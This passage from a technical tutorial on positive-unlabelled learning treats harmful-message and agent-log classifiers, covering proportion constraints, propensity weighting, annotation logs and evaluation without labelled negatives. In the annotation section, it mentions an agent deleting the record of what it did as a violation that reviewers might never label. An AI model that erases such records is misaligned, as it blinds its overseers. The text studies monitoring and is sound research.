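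### Meeting the constraint without changing the ranking

Dividing every labelled share by the same constant leaves the shares in the same order, so a model that can fit each group separately will rank the groups as it would if it treated blanks as negatives, except that some groups may tie at 1. Whether that order is correct depends on how reviewers chose what to label.

In Case 2 the order is correct, because messages with a slur are more likely to be harmful, and those harmful messages are also more likely to be labelled. The survey by Bekker and Davis states this as the *probabilistic gap* assumption, under which positives that resemble negatives are less likely to be labelled. An item's chance of being labelled then rises with its chance of being positive, so the ranking stays correct. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) describes a related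 condition, *invariance of order*: one item is at least as likely to be positive as another if and only if it is at least as likely to be labelled.

These conditions can fail where an automatic filter removes obvious harm before reviewers see it. Suppose reviewers label 60 of the 300 harmful messages that contain a slur and all 200 harmful coded messages. The labelled shares are then 15% for messages with a slur and 20% for coded messages, and the constrained predictions are 0.29 and 0.38. The coded messages now rank higher, although the predicted number of harmful messages is still 500. With these two groups, the order reverses once harmful coded messages are more than 0.75 / 0.20 = 3.75 times as likely to be labelled as harmful messages with a slur.

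The same limitation appears in a logistic model, which gives a message with features x the value

z = w · x + b

and converts z to a probability. The intercept b is the same for every message. Raising it raises all the probabilities and leaves their order unchanged. As b increases, the average prediction rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so for any set of weights w there is exactly one intercept that meets a given proportion. A model that ranks messages badly can therefore satisfy the constraint as precisely as one that ranks them well. Most neural network classifiers have an intercept of this kind in their last layer.

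Training often has an incentive to use it. For a penalty D on the average prediction p̂, the gradients are

∂D/∂b = D′(p̂) × average of f(1 − f),

∂D/∂wⱼ = D′(p̂) × average of f(1 − f)xⱼ.

Every message pushes the intercept in the same direction. If a feature xⱼ is centred on zero, some messages push its weight up while others push it down, and much of the effect cancels. Changing the intercept is then usually the quickest way to reduce the penalty, and any improvement in the ranking has to come from the labelled positives.

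An intercept shift can also misplace positives when labelling is even. In Case 1, treating blanks as negatives gives predictions of 0.39 and 0.10. Adding about 1.0 to z in both groups brings the total to 500, but the predictions become 0.64 and 0.24 instead of 0.75 and 0.20, because the right correction under SCAR is to divide the probabilities by c, not to add a constant to z. In Case 2, adding about 2.0 turns 0.60 and 0.02 into 0.92 and 0.13. These happen to be closer to the truth than the constrained optimum of 1.00 and 0.10, but the developer could not know that from the labels. Both calculations assume that group C stays at zero, but in a real model its scores would start slightly above zero and the shift would raise them too.

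In the extreme case, the model meets the constraint through its intercept alone and makes the constant prediction described earlier. *Transfer Learning Between Related Tasks Using Expected Label Proportions* (2019) reports that Mann and McCallum found this problem in 2007. With three classes in proportions of 50%, 35% and 15%, their method could assign those same probabilities to every item. They suggested a temperature coefficient that penalises such flat predictions. This makes the model strongly favour one class for each item, but it adds no information about which class is right.

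Effland and Collins deliberately shifted the scores in one of their comparison methods. They trained a model that treated untagged words as non-names, then subtracted a constant from every word's "not a name" score. They expected this to work well if the model consistently ranked the names that annotators had missed above true non-names. Because the shift doesn't change the ranking, it can recover only missed positives that already rank near the top.

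### When a total can improve the other parameters

The argument about the intercept is weaker when a model has few parameters and describes how labels arise. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, estimated the risk of breast cancer for 54,746 women aged 45 or under. About 51% of them had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of the tested women received a diagnosis. They required the average risk across all the women to be 2%. The tested women account for about 1.5 percentage points of that 2%, so the untested women must have an average risk of about 1%, a third of the risk in the tested group.

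Without this constraint, the model predicted that risk first rises with age and then falls, which contradicts medical evidence. Testing before the age of 50 is unusual in Britain, so the younger women who had mammograms were at much higher risk than those who did not. The constraint kept the model from predicting cancer in a large share of the younger, untested women, and it learned a more accurate age trend.

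In one simple version of the model, Balachandar and colleagues show that a known prevalence fixes the intercept. They also prove that fixing one parameter does not, on average, make the estimates of the others less precise, and makes them more precise if they depend on the fixed parameter. In simulations with 200 data sets, the prevalence constraint also generally brought the estimates closer to the true values.

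The total could correct the age trend because the model uses one linear formula for every woman's risk and assumes that her chance of being tested rises with that risk. In the four-case example, each group's score can vary separately, so a correct total doesn't constrain the individual scores in the same way. The cancer data also include negative test results, which PU data lack. A moderation team could build a similar model if it recorded every message that reviewers read, including the harmless ones, but the result would depend on the assumed link between risk and review.

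### The Expected Entity Ratio theorem

Case 3 is an instance of a general result. Effland and Collins prove that their loss, which combines the labelled names with a penalty on the share of words in names, recovers the true tags under five premises:

1. The correct tags are deterministic, so the same text always has the same tags.
2. Some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the correct tags for every text.
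3. Annotators make no false positives: they never tag a word that is not part of a name, and never give a name the wrong type.
4. Every word in a name has some chance, however small, of receiving its tag.
5. The target equals the true share of words in names, with no margin.

The penalty can have any positive weight. The theorem concerns the expected loss, which the training loss approaches as more data is drawn from the texts that the target describes.

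Neither part of the loss can be negative, and the correct tagging makes both parts zero, so any model that minimises the loss must also make both zero. Since every name is tagged on some occasion, a labelled loss of zero means that the model gives every true name a probability of 1. The names then account for the whole target share. The model must therefore give every other word a zero probability of being a name, because any positive probability would raise its expected share above the target and make the penalty positive.

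Uneven labelling does not affect this argument as long as no propensity is zero, but it matters a great deal if the other premises fail. Effland and Collins describe their conditions as mild, which is reasonable for names in news text, but the conditions are harder to meet with safety data.

#### Deterministic labels

Moderators often disagree about whether a message is harassment, and the same words can be a threat in one conversation and a quotation in another. A platform can make its labels more consistent by defining the correct answer as the majority vote of a fixed panel. The premise still fails if the panel has context that is missing from the model's input.

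A small departure from separability can undo most of the correction. Suppose the model's extra features in Case 3 are imperfect. They sort each group into messages that look harmful, 95% of which are harmful, and messages that look harmless, a few of which are harmful too. Reviewers again label 80% of the harmful messages in group A and 10% in group B.

| Kind of message | Messages | Harmful | Labelled | True share | Prediction |
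|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur, looks harmful | 300 | 285 | 228 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Slur, looks harmless | 100 | 15 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Coded phrase, looks harmful | 200 | 190 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Coded phrase, looks harmless | 800 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The model scores harmless-looking messages with a slur higher than harmful-looking coded messages, although the coded ones are six times as likely to be harmful. It predicts 125 positives in Group B, compared with 100 in Case 2 and a true count of 200. Nearly separable classes are not enough to correct the bias when one kind of positive is eight times as likely to be labelled as another.

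#### A model that can represent the correct labels

A large pretrained network can probably make most of the distinctions that moderators make, provided the input contains the necessary information. Agent logs are a likely exception. If a run is longer than the model's input window, the step that broke the rule may fall outside the window, in which case no parameter setting can produce the right answer.

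Effland and Collins also note that log-linear models do not strictly meet the premise, because their probabilities never reach exactly 0 or 1. The probabilities can get as close as needed, so this matters little in practice.

#### No false positives

A few wrong labels can shift many predicted positives to harmless messages. If, in Case 3, reviewers also mark 10 of the 100 harmless messages with a slur as harmful, these messages have a labelled share of 10%, the same as the harmful coded messages. Once the harmful messages with a slur have reached 1, the remaining 200 predicted positives are spread evenly over the messages in these two groups, at 0.67 each. The 10 wrong labels, out of 270, therefore shift 67 predicted positives to harmless messages.

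Wrong labels do the most damage where correct labels are sparse, because there are few correct ones to offset each wrong one. Before training, a platform could have a second reviewer check the labels in any category with a low labelling rate.

#### Some chance of a label for every positive

Reviewers cannot label a harm that appears after they have finished labelling, or one that they fail to recognise. Agent logs have the same gap if experts stop reading at the first clear violation, because they will never label behaviour that occurs only after an earlier violation, such as an agent deleting the record of what it did.

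A platform that sends some messages to reviewers at random meets this premise in principle, but a very small chance of being labelled may not help in a finite data set. If each of 200 harmful coded messages has a 0.1% chance of a label, there is an 82% chance that none of them gets one, which is Case 4 again. The propensity would have to be about 1.5% to give a 95% chance of at least one label.

Effland and Collins's experiments suggest that the premises are sufficient but not always necessary. One of their simulations imitates annotators who don't speak the language. It chooses names and removes the tags from every mention of them until half the tags are gone, then adds false tags until 10% are wrong. The data therefore contain wrong labels and names that are never tagged. The model still reached an average F1 score of 75.8 on seven data sets, compared with 85.6 for a model trained on complete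 labels. An untagged city name appears in much the same kinds of sentence as a tagged one, so the network can generalise from one to the other. But a new kind of abuse with its own vocabulary may have much less in common with what reviewers have labelled.

#### An exact proportion

Audits give a range for the true rate, and setting the target too low has different effects from setting it too high. If the developer in Case 3 sets the target at 4%, the harmful messages with a slur still get a probability of 1, but the harmful coded messages fall to 0.5, so the whole shortfall is in the kind with the fewest labels. If the target is 6%, both kinds reach 1, and the model can place the remaining 100 predicted positives on any harmless messages without increasing the training loss. This fits Effland and Collins's finding that a target well above the true share reduced performance more than one below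 it. But their F1 score covers all names together, so it could obscure a large drop in performance on a rarely labelled kind.

### Unlimited data and finite data sets

The theorem assumes unlimited data in which any harmful text will eventually appear with a label. On a real platform, most messages appear only once, either labelled or unlabelled. A network can then bring both parts of the loss close to zero by memorising the labelled messages, without learning to recognise new ones. The outcome for each unlabelled message, as for the coded messages in Case 4, depends on whether the network treats it like the labelled messages it resembles.

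*One Positive Label is Sufficient* (Xu, Qiao and colleagues, 2022) constructs a loss for multi-label data with one positive label per item. The average of this loss equals the loss with complete labels, but calculating it requires the true probability that each category applies to each item, which is what the classifier is supposed to learn. Xu and colleagues estimate these probabilities during training from the observed labels, each item's nearest neighbours and the classifier's own output. The estimates are likely to be poor for a category whose members rarely have labelled neighbours, so the method relies on similarity between items, as a proportion constraint does.

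The amount of data needed is only partly known. Effland and Collins leave it to future work to prove that their trained model approaches the correct one as the data set grows. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, prove upper and lower bounds on the numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples that PU learning requires, including in some settings without SCAR. Their analysis does not assume that the developer knows π, so it does not show how many fewer examples would be needed if π were known.

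## What to do when some kinds of positives are labelled less often

In Case 2, reviewers labelled 240 of the 300 harmful messages that contain a slur (group A) and 20 of the 200 that contain a coded phrase (group B). Holding the total number of predicted positives at 500 made the classifier predict 100 too many in group A and 100 too few in group B. To correct this, the developer needs to know either the proportion of positives in each group or the chance that a positive in each group gets labelled.

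### A separate proportion for each group

Suppose the developer knows that 75% of group A, 20% of group B and none of the remaining messages (group C) are harmful. Training can then apply three constraints instead of one:

400 f_A = 300, 1,000 f_B = 200, 8,600 f_C = 0.

The predictions become 0.75, 0.20 and 0, no matter how unevenly reviewers labelled the two groups. With a rate penalty, each group gets its own term. Each term needs its own running average, because a batch of 64 contains only two or three messages from group A.

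Group proportions can also correct the predictions within each group. In the earlier example of nearly separable classes, each group was split into messages that look harmful and messages that look harmless. The table compares the two types of constraint on the same labels.

| Kind of message | True share | One overall rate | A rate for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slur, looks harmful | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
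| Slur, looks harmless | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Coded phrase, looks harmful | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Coded phrase, looks harmless | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The group rates recover every true share because labelling is even within each group, at 80% in A and 10% in B. The groups therefore have to be based on whatever made labelling uneven. Splitting the messages by language would not help if reviewers miss the coded phrase in every language.

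An audit can estimate each group's rate of harmful messages. For group A or B, reading 200 random messages gives an estimate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Group C needs a much larger sample, because if reviewers find nothing harmful in 200 messages, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 130 harmful messages in the group. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they would have to read about 3,000 messages and find none harmful.

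Estimating the group rates from the labels is less reliable. Bekker and Davis show that it can work in principle if every group contains some items that are certainly positive. For example, a web page with a "buy" button is commercial, whatever else influenced its labelling. In their newsgroup experiment, however, the chance of a label depended on three words, which made eight groups. Treating each group as a separate problem gave an average F1 score of 0.38, compared with 0.60 for ignoring the groups. Splitting the data leaves each classifier with fewer examples and prevents it from using what the groups have in common.

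### Weighting labels by their propensity

A developer who knows the labelling propensity e(x) doesn't need the group proportions. If m positives share the features x, reviewers label about m × e(x) of them. Each labelled positive therefore stands for 1/e(x) positives, itself and 1/e(x) − 1 that reviewers missed. In Case 2 this gives

240 / 0.8 + 20 / 0.1 = 300 + 200 = 500.

The weights recover the number of positives in each group and also the overall proportion, 5%.

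To use the weights in training, Bekker and colleagues give each labelled item the loss

(1/e) × (loss as a positive) + (1 − 1/e) × (loss as a negative),

and give each unlabelled item the ordinary loss as a negative. The second weight is below zero whenever e is below 1, and it cancels the loss on missed positives that training wrongly treats as negatives. In group B, the 20 labels contribute a positive weight of 200 and a negative weight of 20 × (1 − 10) = −180. The 980 unlabelled messages add 980, which leaves 800. The best score is then 200 / 1,000 = 0.20, the true share. The same sum for group A gives 300 / 400 = 0.75.

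The loss is unbiased for any model. A positive item has a label with probability e, so its average loss is

e × [(1/e) δ₁ + (1 − 1/e) δ₀] + (1 − e) δ₀ = δ₁,

where δ₁ and δ₀ are its losses as a positive and as a negative. A negative item never has a label, so its loss is always δ₀. If e is the same for every positive, this is the unbiased risk of uPU.

The drawback is that 20 labels now stand for 200 messages. Even if the developer knows e exactly, chance affects how many positives reviewers label, so the weighted count for group B has a standard error of about 42, compared with 9 for group A, although group A has more positives. Mistakes in e add to this uncertainty.

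| Propensity used for group B (true value 0.10) | Positives that 20 labels stand for | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 200 | 0.20 |
| 0.15 | 133 | 0.13 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 0.10 |

In group A, using a propensity of 0.75 instead of 0.80 raises the count only from 300 to 320. Bekker and colleagues show that the bias depends on the ratio of the true propensity to the estimate, so underestimating a propensity is more dangerous than overestimating it. Propensities for negatives don't matter because negatives are never labelled.

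Bekker and colleagues also give an error bound for known propensities, and *PUe* repeats it. The bound is too optimistic because it does not contain the propensity e. Its proof assumes that no item's weighted loss exceeds the largest ordinary loss, but a labelled item's weighted loss can be 1/e times as large. For example, if 10,000 positives each have a 1% chance of being labelled and a model calls them all negative, the true error is 1 per item and the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.10. The published bound puts the estimate within 0.014 of the truth 95% of the time.

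*PUe* makes the weights more stable by rescaling them to sum to one and multiplying by the known class proportion, π. If the developer underestimates every propensity by half, the rescaling cancels the mistake, but it can't correct a mistake that affects only one group. If the developer uses a propensity of 0.05 for group B and the right value for group A, the rescaling changes the counts from 300 and 400 to 214 and 286, which corrects the total but not the split between the groups.

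### Learning the propensity from the data

The labels alone don't determine e(x), just as they don't determine π. The developer observes only the labelled share of each kind of message, which equals e(x) times the true share of positives. In *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data*, Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) prove that if e(x) can take any form, even a region of pure positives is not enough to determine it. They give two sets of assumptions that are enough.

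The first is that the classes are separable. Every item that looks like a labelled one is then positive, so e(x) is simply the labelled share. The second allows the classes to overlap but assumes that e(x) is proportional to the chance of being positive, so that reviewers label typical cases more often. It also requires some region of pure positives. If h(x) is the labelled share and k is its highest value, then

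e(x) = √(k × h(x)).

The table applies these rules to Case 2, where the model can see only the kind of message and neither assumption is true.

| Assumption | e in A and B | Implied positives in A and B |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.80 and 0.10 | 300 and 200 |
| Even labelling, known overall rate | 0.52 and 0.52 | 462 and 38 |
| Separable classes | 0.60 and 0.02 | 400 and 1,000 |
| Propensity proportional to the chance of being positive | 0.60 and 0.11 | 400 and 183 |

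Assuming separability when the classes overlap treats every message in both groups as a positive. A similar failure may explain one of Gerych and colleagues' results. On census records with overlapping classes, weights based on separability gave a classification error of 75%, compared with 25% for weights based on the proportional rule. Each rule worked well when its assumption roughly held. On Yelp reviews with arbitrary propensities, the separable rule had an average error in e(x) of 0.15, compared with 0.25 when assuming a constant propensity. With proportional propensities, the proportional rule had an average error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 when assuming a constant propensity.

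#### Joint estimation

Bekker and colleagues learn the classifier and the propensity e(x) together. They assume that e(x) depends on only some of the features, such as those a reviewer could see or understand. They use the alternating algorithm from the newsgroup experiment, with e(x) in place of the constant c. In each round, they also retrain the propensity model to predict which of the likely positives have labels.

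The extra features help because they can reveal items in each group that are almost certainly positive. In the nearly separable example, reviewers labelled 76% of the harmful-looking messages that contained a slur and 9.5% of the harmful-looking coded messages. Using these rates as the group propensities gives estimates of 316 and 211 positives, close to the true 300 and 200.

In the newsgroup experiment, joint estimation had an average F1 score of 0.69, the same as using the true propensities, but the developer had to tell the algorithm which three words affected labelling. Gerych and colleagues object that many wrong pairs of classifier and propensity explain the labels as well as the correct pair does, including the pair in which reviewers labelled every positive. Bekker and Davis tried to keep the algorithm from reaching that answer by multiplying the estimated propensities by 0.9 in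 every round.

Joint estimation also did better in a later test by Bekker and colleagues on eight data sets. They describe the recovered propensities as very accurate because the mean squared error was below 0.1 on all but one data set. That is a weak standard, since the true propensities lay between 0.2 and 0.8 and always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.09. However, they also report that many of the errors were close to zero.

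Their results also support the argument about Case 2. Treating blanks as negatives sometimes did better than methods that assumed even labelling and aimed for the right number of positives. Bekker and colleagues explain that a method that marks the wrong blanks as positive adds false positives without removing the false negatives.

#### Adding weights to a proportion method

*PUe* trains a network to separate labelled items from unlabelled ones and uses its output as e(x). An extra term keeps the sum of the outputs near the number of labels, which discourages the network from memorising them. But the output estimates the labelled share, which equals the propensity only if the classes are separable. In Case 2, a network that fitted the labelled shares exactly would return 0.60 and 0.02. After rescaling, every message in both groups would score 0.36, so the model could no longer rank slurs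 above coded phrases.

The published test used CIFAR-10 photographs of vehicles and animals, two classes that barely overlap. The researchers added the weights to Dist-PU, the rate-matching method described earlier, and used the correct π of 40% and 1,000 labelled vehicles. They varied how the labels were divided among the four types of vehicle.

| Share of labels for each type of vehicle | Dist-PU accuracy | With propensity weights |
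|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| 10%, 10%, 30%, 50% | 90.8% | 91.5% |
| 72%, 15%, 10%, 3% | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| 8%, 86%, 2%, 4% | 86.7% | 88.2% |

With the third division of labels, accuracy fell by 7.4 points even though the method had the right overall proportion. The weights recovered about a third of that loss. The type with 3% of the labels had 30 labelled images out of 5,000, so each label represented about 167 images. *PUe* attributes the smaller gain in the last row to propensities close to zero.

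#### Clustering instead of estimating

*A proposal for PU classification under Non-SCAR using clustering and logistic model* (Furmańczyk and Paczutkowski, 2026) describes a method that avoids estimating e(x). The method mixes some labelled positives into the unlabelled examples, divides the mixture into two clusters, and treats the cluster with more of the labelled positives as positive. It then trains a logistic regression on these cluster labels. Across 12 data sets with uneven labelling, average accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.64 for treating unlabelled examples as negatives. But the F1 score fell from 0.63 to between 0.54 and 0.56, and ranking performance also fell slightly. Positives made up at least half of every data set. If only 0.5% of messages are harmful, there is little reason to expect either cluster to contain mainly harmful messages.

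### Using confidence scores to rank items

Reviewers can supply some of the missing information by recording how sure they are. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data with Confidence*, assume that each labelled positive comes with a confidence r, the probability that an item with its features is positive. Several annotators' votes could provide this. The labelled share is e(x) times the chance of being positive, so

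1 / e(x) = r / (labelled share).

In Case 2, the weight is 0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25 for group A and 0.20 / 0.02 = 10 for group B, which are the values required for propensity weighting. The classes can overlap, and e(x) can take any form as long as it is above zero for every positive.

Kumagai and colleagues use these weights to train a model to rank positives above negatives. The developer doesn't need to know π or the labelling rate, because neither affects which ranking is best. The confidence scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. The best ranking stays the same if they are systematically too high or too low, as long as they are in the right order. A platform that knows π is 5% could flag the top-scoring 5% of messages, although a ranking alone does not provide probabilities.

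The main experiments used four image and two tabular data sets. Each training set had 5,000 items, of which 5% to 20% were positive. A biased procedure labelled a tenth of the positives, so each set had 25 to 100 labelled positives. The researchers ran every setting ten times and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random positive ranks above a random negative. In two further tests, confidence came from human annotators' votes.

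| Data | With confidence | Without confidence | Ranking method assuming even labelling | Blanks as negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.883 | 0.858 |
| Clothing | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.941 | 0.917 |
| House numbers | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.670 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.864 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.801 |
| Diabetes | 0.734 | 0.693 | 0.717 | 0.736 |
| Blood | 0.551 | 0.529 | 0.540 | 0.541 |
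| CIFAR-10, human votes | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.581 | 0.478 |
| Clothing, human votes | 0.829 | 0.819 | 0.832 | 0.782 |

On the first six data sets, the method scored on average less than 0.01 higher than the ranking method that assumes even labelling. Even that small gain relied on unusually good confidence scores, from a classifier trained on 10,000 fully labelled items. A developer with that many labels could train the safety classifier on them directly. On CIFAR-10, confidence scores based on human votes made almost no difference, and nearly all of them were close to one. Such scores are likely to be more useful in moderation, where reviewers disagree more often, but these experiments did not test that.

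### When the positives change but the negatives do not

Propensity weighting fails if a new kind of harm has no labels. Hammoudeh and Lowd's *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* describes an alternative that learns what harmless items look like and treats the rest as harmful. The method needs labelled positives, an older unlabelled pool whose positives have the same distribution as the labelled ones, a new unlabelled pool, and the class proportion in each pool. The negatives must have the same distribution in both pools, but the positives can be completely different.

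Suppose abusers adopted the coded phrase only recently. Last year's pool had 9,800 messages, including 300 harmful ones that all contained slurs. The developer uses ordinary PU learning on that pool to estimate how likely each message is to be harmless, then weights the messages by these estimates to turn the pool into a sample of harmless messages. Finally, the developer scales this sample to 95% of the new pool and subtracts it.

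| Kind of message | New pool | Expected harmless messages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slur | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| Coded phrase | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Neither | 8,600 | 8,600 | 0 |

The difference gives the right number of harmful coded messages even though none of them are labelled. In practice, the subtraction happens inside the training loss, much as uPU subtracts the positives from the pool. Hammoudeh and Lowd also derive a version that combines the two steps into one loss, so that mistakes in the first step don't carry over into the second.

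They suggest spam and malware as suitable uses, because attackers change their methods quickly while legitimate material changes slowly. Ordinary conversation may be less stable. If harmless users pick up the phrase and send 100 more messages containing it, the calculation will count those messages as harassment too. When both classes change arbitrarily, learning is impossible without more data or further assumptions.

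### Where no positive can get a label

In Case 4, where e(x) is zero for the coded phrase, only new labels or an outside assumption, such as the fixed-negatives assumption, can help. A known group proportion is less informative because it shows that 200 of the 1,000 coded messages are harmful, but not which ones.

If the platform knows about the phrase, reviewers can read 100 random coded messages and expect to find about 20 harmful ones, as many as they labelled in Case 2. This also gives an estimate of the share of coded messages that are harmful. If nobody knows about the phrase, reviewers have to read random messages from the whole pool. Only 2% of those are harmful coded messages, so reading 100 would turn up about two.

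### What to record during annotation

A platform can measure much of e(x) directly. A message gets a label only if a reviewer sees it, recognises the harm and saves the verdict. Bekker and Davis describe the same process in a hospital that tests both ill and healthy patients but stores only the positive results. There, the propensity is the chance of a test multiplied by the chance that the hospital stores the result.

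For every item that a reviewer opens, the annotation log should contain:

- the verdict, including "harmless", and the categories the reviewer checked;
- the reason for selection, such as a random draw, a user report or a filter score, with the filter's version and threshold;
- the probability of selection at the time;
- the reviewer, the date and the version of the rules;
- for an agent log, the last step that the reviewer read.

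Suppose that, according to the log, reviewers read 125 of the 1,000 coded messages, chosen at random within the group, and marked 20 as harmful. If they recognise 80% of the harm they see, the propensity is 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10. The developer can also use the log to calculate the share of the group that is harmful. Reviewers marked 16% of the messages they read as harmful, so the share is 16% / 0.8 = 20%. Without the 105 "harmless" verdicts, the developer would have only the 20 labels and could calculate neither figure.

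The platform can measure recognition by putting known harmful messages back into the queue and counting how many of them reviewers mark. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* uses a similar test for a single labelling rate, continuing until it has received at least 8 ln(8/δ) labels, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. At δ = 5% this is 41 labels, or about 51 known messages if reviewers recognise 80% of them. A platform would have to repeat the test for each group. The result may also be too high, because somebody has already recognised the known messages.

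The log must include any other variables that affected selection, such as the sender's past offences. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) points out that modelling the data is impossible without them. The classifier doesn't have to use these variables as inputs, because the weighted loss uses only each labelled item's propensity.

Logging doesn't help if reviewers never see items below a fixed score, whether the score comes from a text filter or an agent monitor. Sending reviewers a random 1% of the low-scoring items as well solves the problem, although each positive they label this way represents at least 100 positives.

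## Detecting failure without complete labels

A classifier trained with a proportion constraint will usually flag a share of messages close to the class proportion, π, even if it flags the wrong ones. The developer still needs to know how many harmful messages the classifier misses and how many of its flags are wrong. Standard tests for this use labelled negatives, which PU data lack.

### Precision from recall and the class proportion

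*Recall* is the share of positives that the classifier flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged items that are positive. The share of all items that are both positive and flagged equals π × recall. It also equals the predicted positive rate × precision, so

precision = π × recall / predicted positive rate.

The predicted positive rate is the share of all items that the classifier flags, not its average score. Suppose 5% of a platform's 10,000 messages are harmful and a classifier flags 8% of all messages. It flags 80 of 100 labelled positives that the developer kept out of training, so its estimated recall is 80%. The estimated precision is 5% × 80% / 8% = 50%. In counts, the classifier flags 800 messages and finds 400 of the 500 harmful ones.

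*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) points out that a developer can estimate recall directly from labelled positives but needs π to estimate precision. Any error in π causes a proportional error in the precision estimate. If the true proportion were 4%, the precision would be 40%, and at 6% it would be 60%. Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, extend the approach to every measure computed from counts of right and wrong decisions. One such measure is the false positive rate, which in the example is (8% − 4%) / 95% = 4.2%.

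These estimates assume SCAR. In Case 2 of the earlier example, reviewers labelled 240 of the 300 harmful messages that contained a slur but only 20 of the 200 that contained a coded phrase. Suppose the developer has to choose between two models that each flag 500 messages.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on harmful messages with a slur | 90% | 70% |
| Recall on harmful coded messages | 10% | 70% |
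| Recall on the labelled positives | 84% | 70% |
| True recall | 58% | 70% |

The worse model scores higher on the labelled positives. Weighting each labelled positive by 1/e(x) corrects this. Model 1 flags 216 labelled messages with a slur and 2 labelled coded messages, which stand for 216/0.8 + 2/0.1 = 290 of the 500 positives, or 58%. But this estimate is fragile, because flagging one more labelled coded message would add 10 positives to it.

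Sometimes the estimated precision is well above 100%, which means that the labelled positives are unrepresentative or that π is too high. For example, a classifier that flags all 400 messages with a slur and nothing else has a recall of 92% on the labelled positives, so its estimated precision is 5% × 92% / 4% = 115%, while its true precision is 75%.

Agent monitoring can produce the same problem. Yan and colleagues search a monitor's alarms for safe runs, and propose taking their labelled examples of safe runs from routine ones that raised no alarm or that the monitor confidently judged safe. They warn that these examples may not represent the safe runs that did raise an alarm. A classifier could recognise nearly all the routine runs as safe and still fail to recognise most of the false alarms as safe.

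### A separate threshold for screening

If a classifier flags exactly a share π of all items, π cancels out of the formula and precision equals recall. This threshold suits a platform that considers false positives and false negatives equally bad, but a screen that must miss very few positives needs a lower one.

In the earlier example of nearly separable classes, a model that gives every message its true probability of being harmful meets the constraint at every threshold in the table, because those probabilities average 5%.

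| Flag messages scoring above | Messages flagged | Harmful messages found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 475 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 600 | 490 | 98% | 82% |
| 0.01 | 1,400 | 500 | 100% | 36% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 sends reviewers 100 more messages, 15 of which are harmful. Reviewers must read another 800 messages to find the last 10 harmful ones.

The developer should choose the score threshold after training and keep the training target at the true proportion, since a higher target could add flags on harmless messages of any kind. To reach 98% recall, the developer can set the threshold at the score that 98% of the held-out positives exceed. If reviewers labelled some kinds of harm less often, each kind needs its own check.

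A classifier can have an average score of π and still flag a different share of messages. If a model can detect only slurs and the coded phrase, the correct scores for messages containing them are 0.75 and 0.20 respectively. The model's scores average 5% over all messages, but a threshold of 0.5 flags only 4% of them.

### Choosing a model without negatives

*Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (Saunders and Freitas, 2022) reviews how 51 articles tested their methods and notes that researchers cannot calculate many standard measures precisely without full labels. In published experiments, researchers usually avoid this problem by hiding labels in a fully labelled data set. They can then use the hidden labels to choose settings, which a developer with real positive-unlabelled data cannot do.

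*Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 methods under the same rules and identifies two problems with earlier comparisons. Many methods relied on validation data with labelled negatives to choose a model or decide when to stop training, but a developer who had those negatives could also use them for training. Earlier comparisons also applied methods designed for a fresh unlabelled pool to a single partly labelled sample. The unlabelled examples in that sample contain positives at the lower rate β, so the methods received the wrong proportion.

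To choose a model without negatives, Wang and colleagues use two measures. *Proxy accuracy* is

2π × recall on labelled positives + share of the pool that the classifier does not flag.

Under SCAR, the score's expected value is the true accuracy plus π, so the model with the highest expected score is also the most accurate. The score is another form of the error-rate formula from Dist-PU. With a single partly labelled sample, the pool must include the labelled items.

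*Proxy AUC* is the chance that a random labelled positive scores higher than a random unlabelled item, with ties counting as half, and computing it doesn't require π. Even a perfect ranking has a proxy AUC of only 0.975 on a pool with 5% positives, because a labelled positive outranks a positive in the pool only half the time. This lowers proxy AUC but does not change which model has the best expected ranking.

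Using true labels to choose which version of a model to keep can make a training method look much better than it would be in practice. On CIFAR-10, the Holistic-PU method reached 81.8% accuracy with true labels used for selection, but only 50.2% with proxy accuracy. Half the test images were positive, so 50% is no better than chance.

Proxy AUC has a different weakness because it measures only how well a classifier ranks examples. The version of the P3MIX-E method selected by proxy AUC had an AUC of 92.6% but labelled every test image positive. The selected versions of VPU, another method in the comparison, had an average AUC of 92.9% but found only 33% of the positives. A developer who selects by proxy AUC must therefore set the threshold separately.

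Correcting the mismatch between samples changed the ranking of the methods. The correction adds the labelled positives back to the pool when calculating the loss on unlabelled items, as described earlier for uPU. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two divisions of CIFAR-10's ten classes, with proxy accuracy used for selection. The positives are four kinds of vehicle plus birds in the first division, and four kinds of animal plus trucks in the second.

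| Method | First division | First, corrected | Second division | Second, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uPU | 80.2 | 85.9 | 66.2 | 77.2 |
| nnPU | 82.0 | 85.5 | 74.3 | 77.7 |
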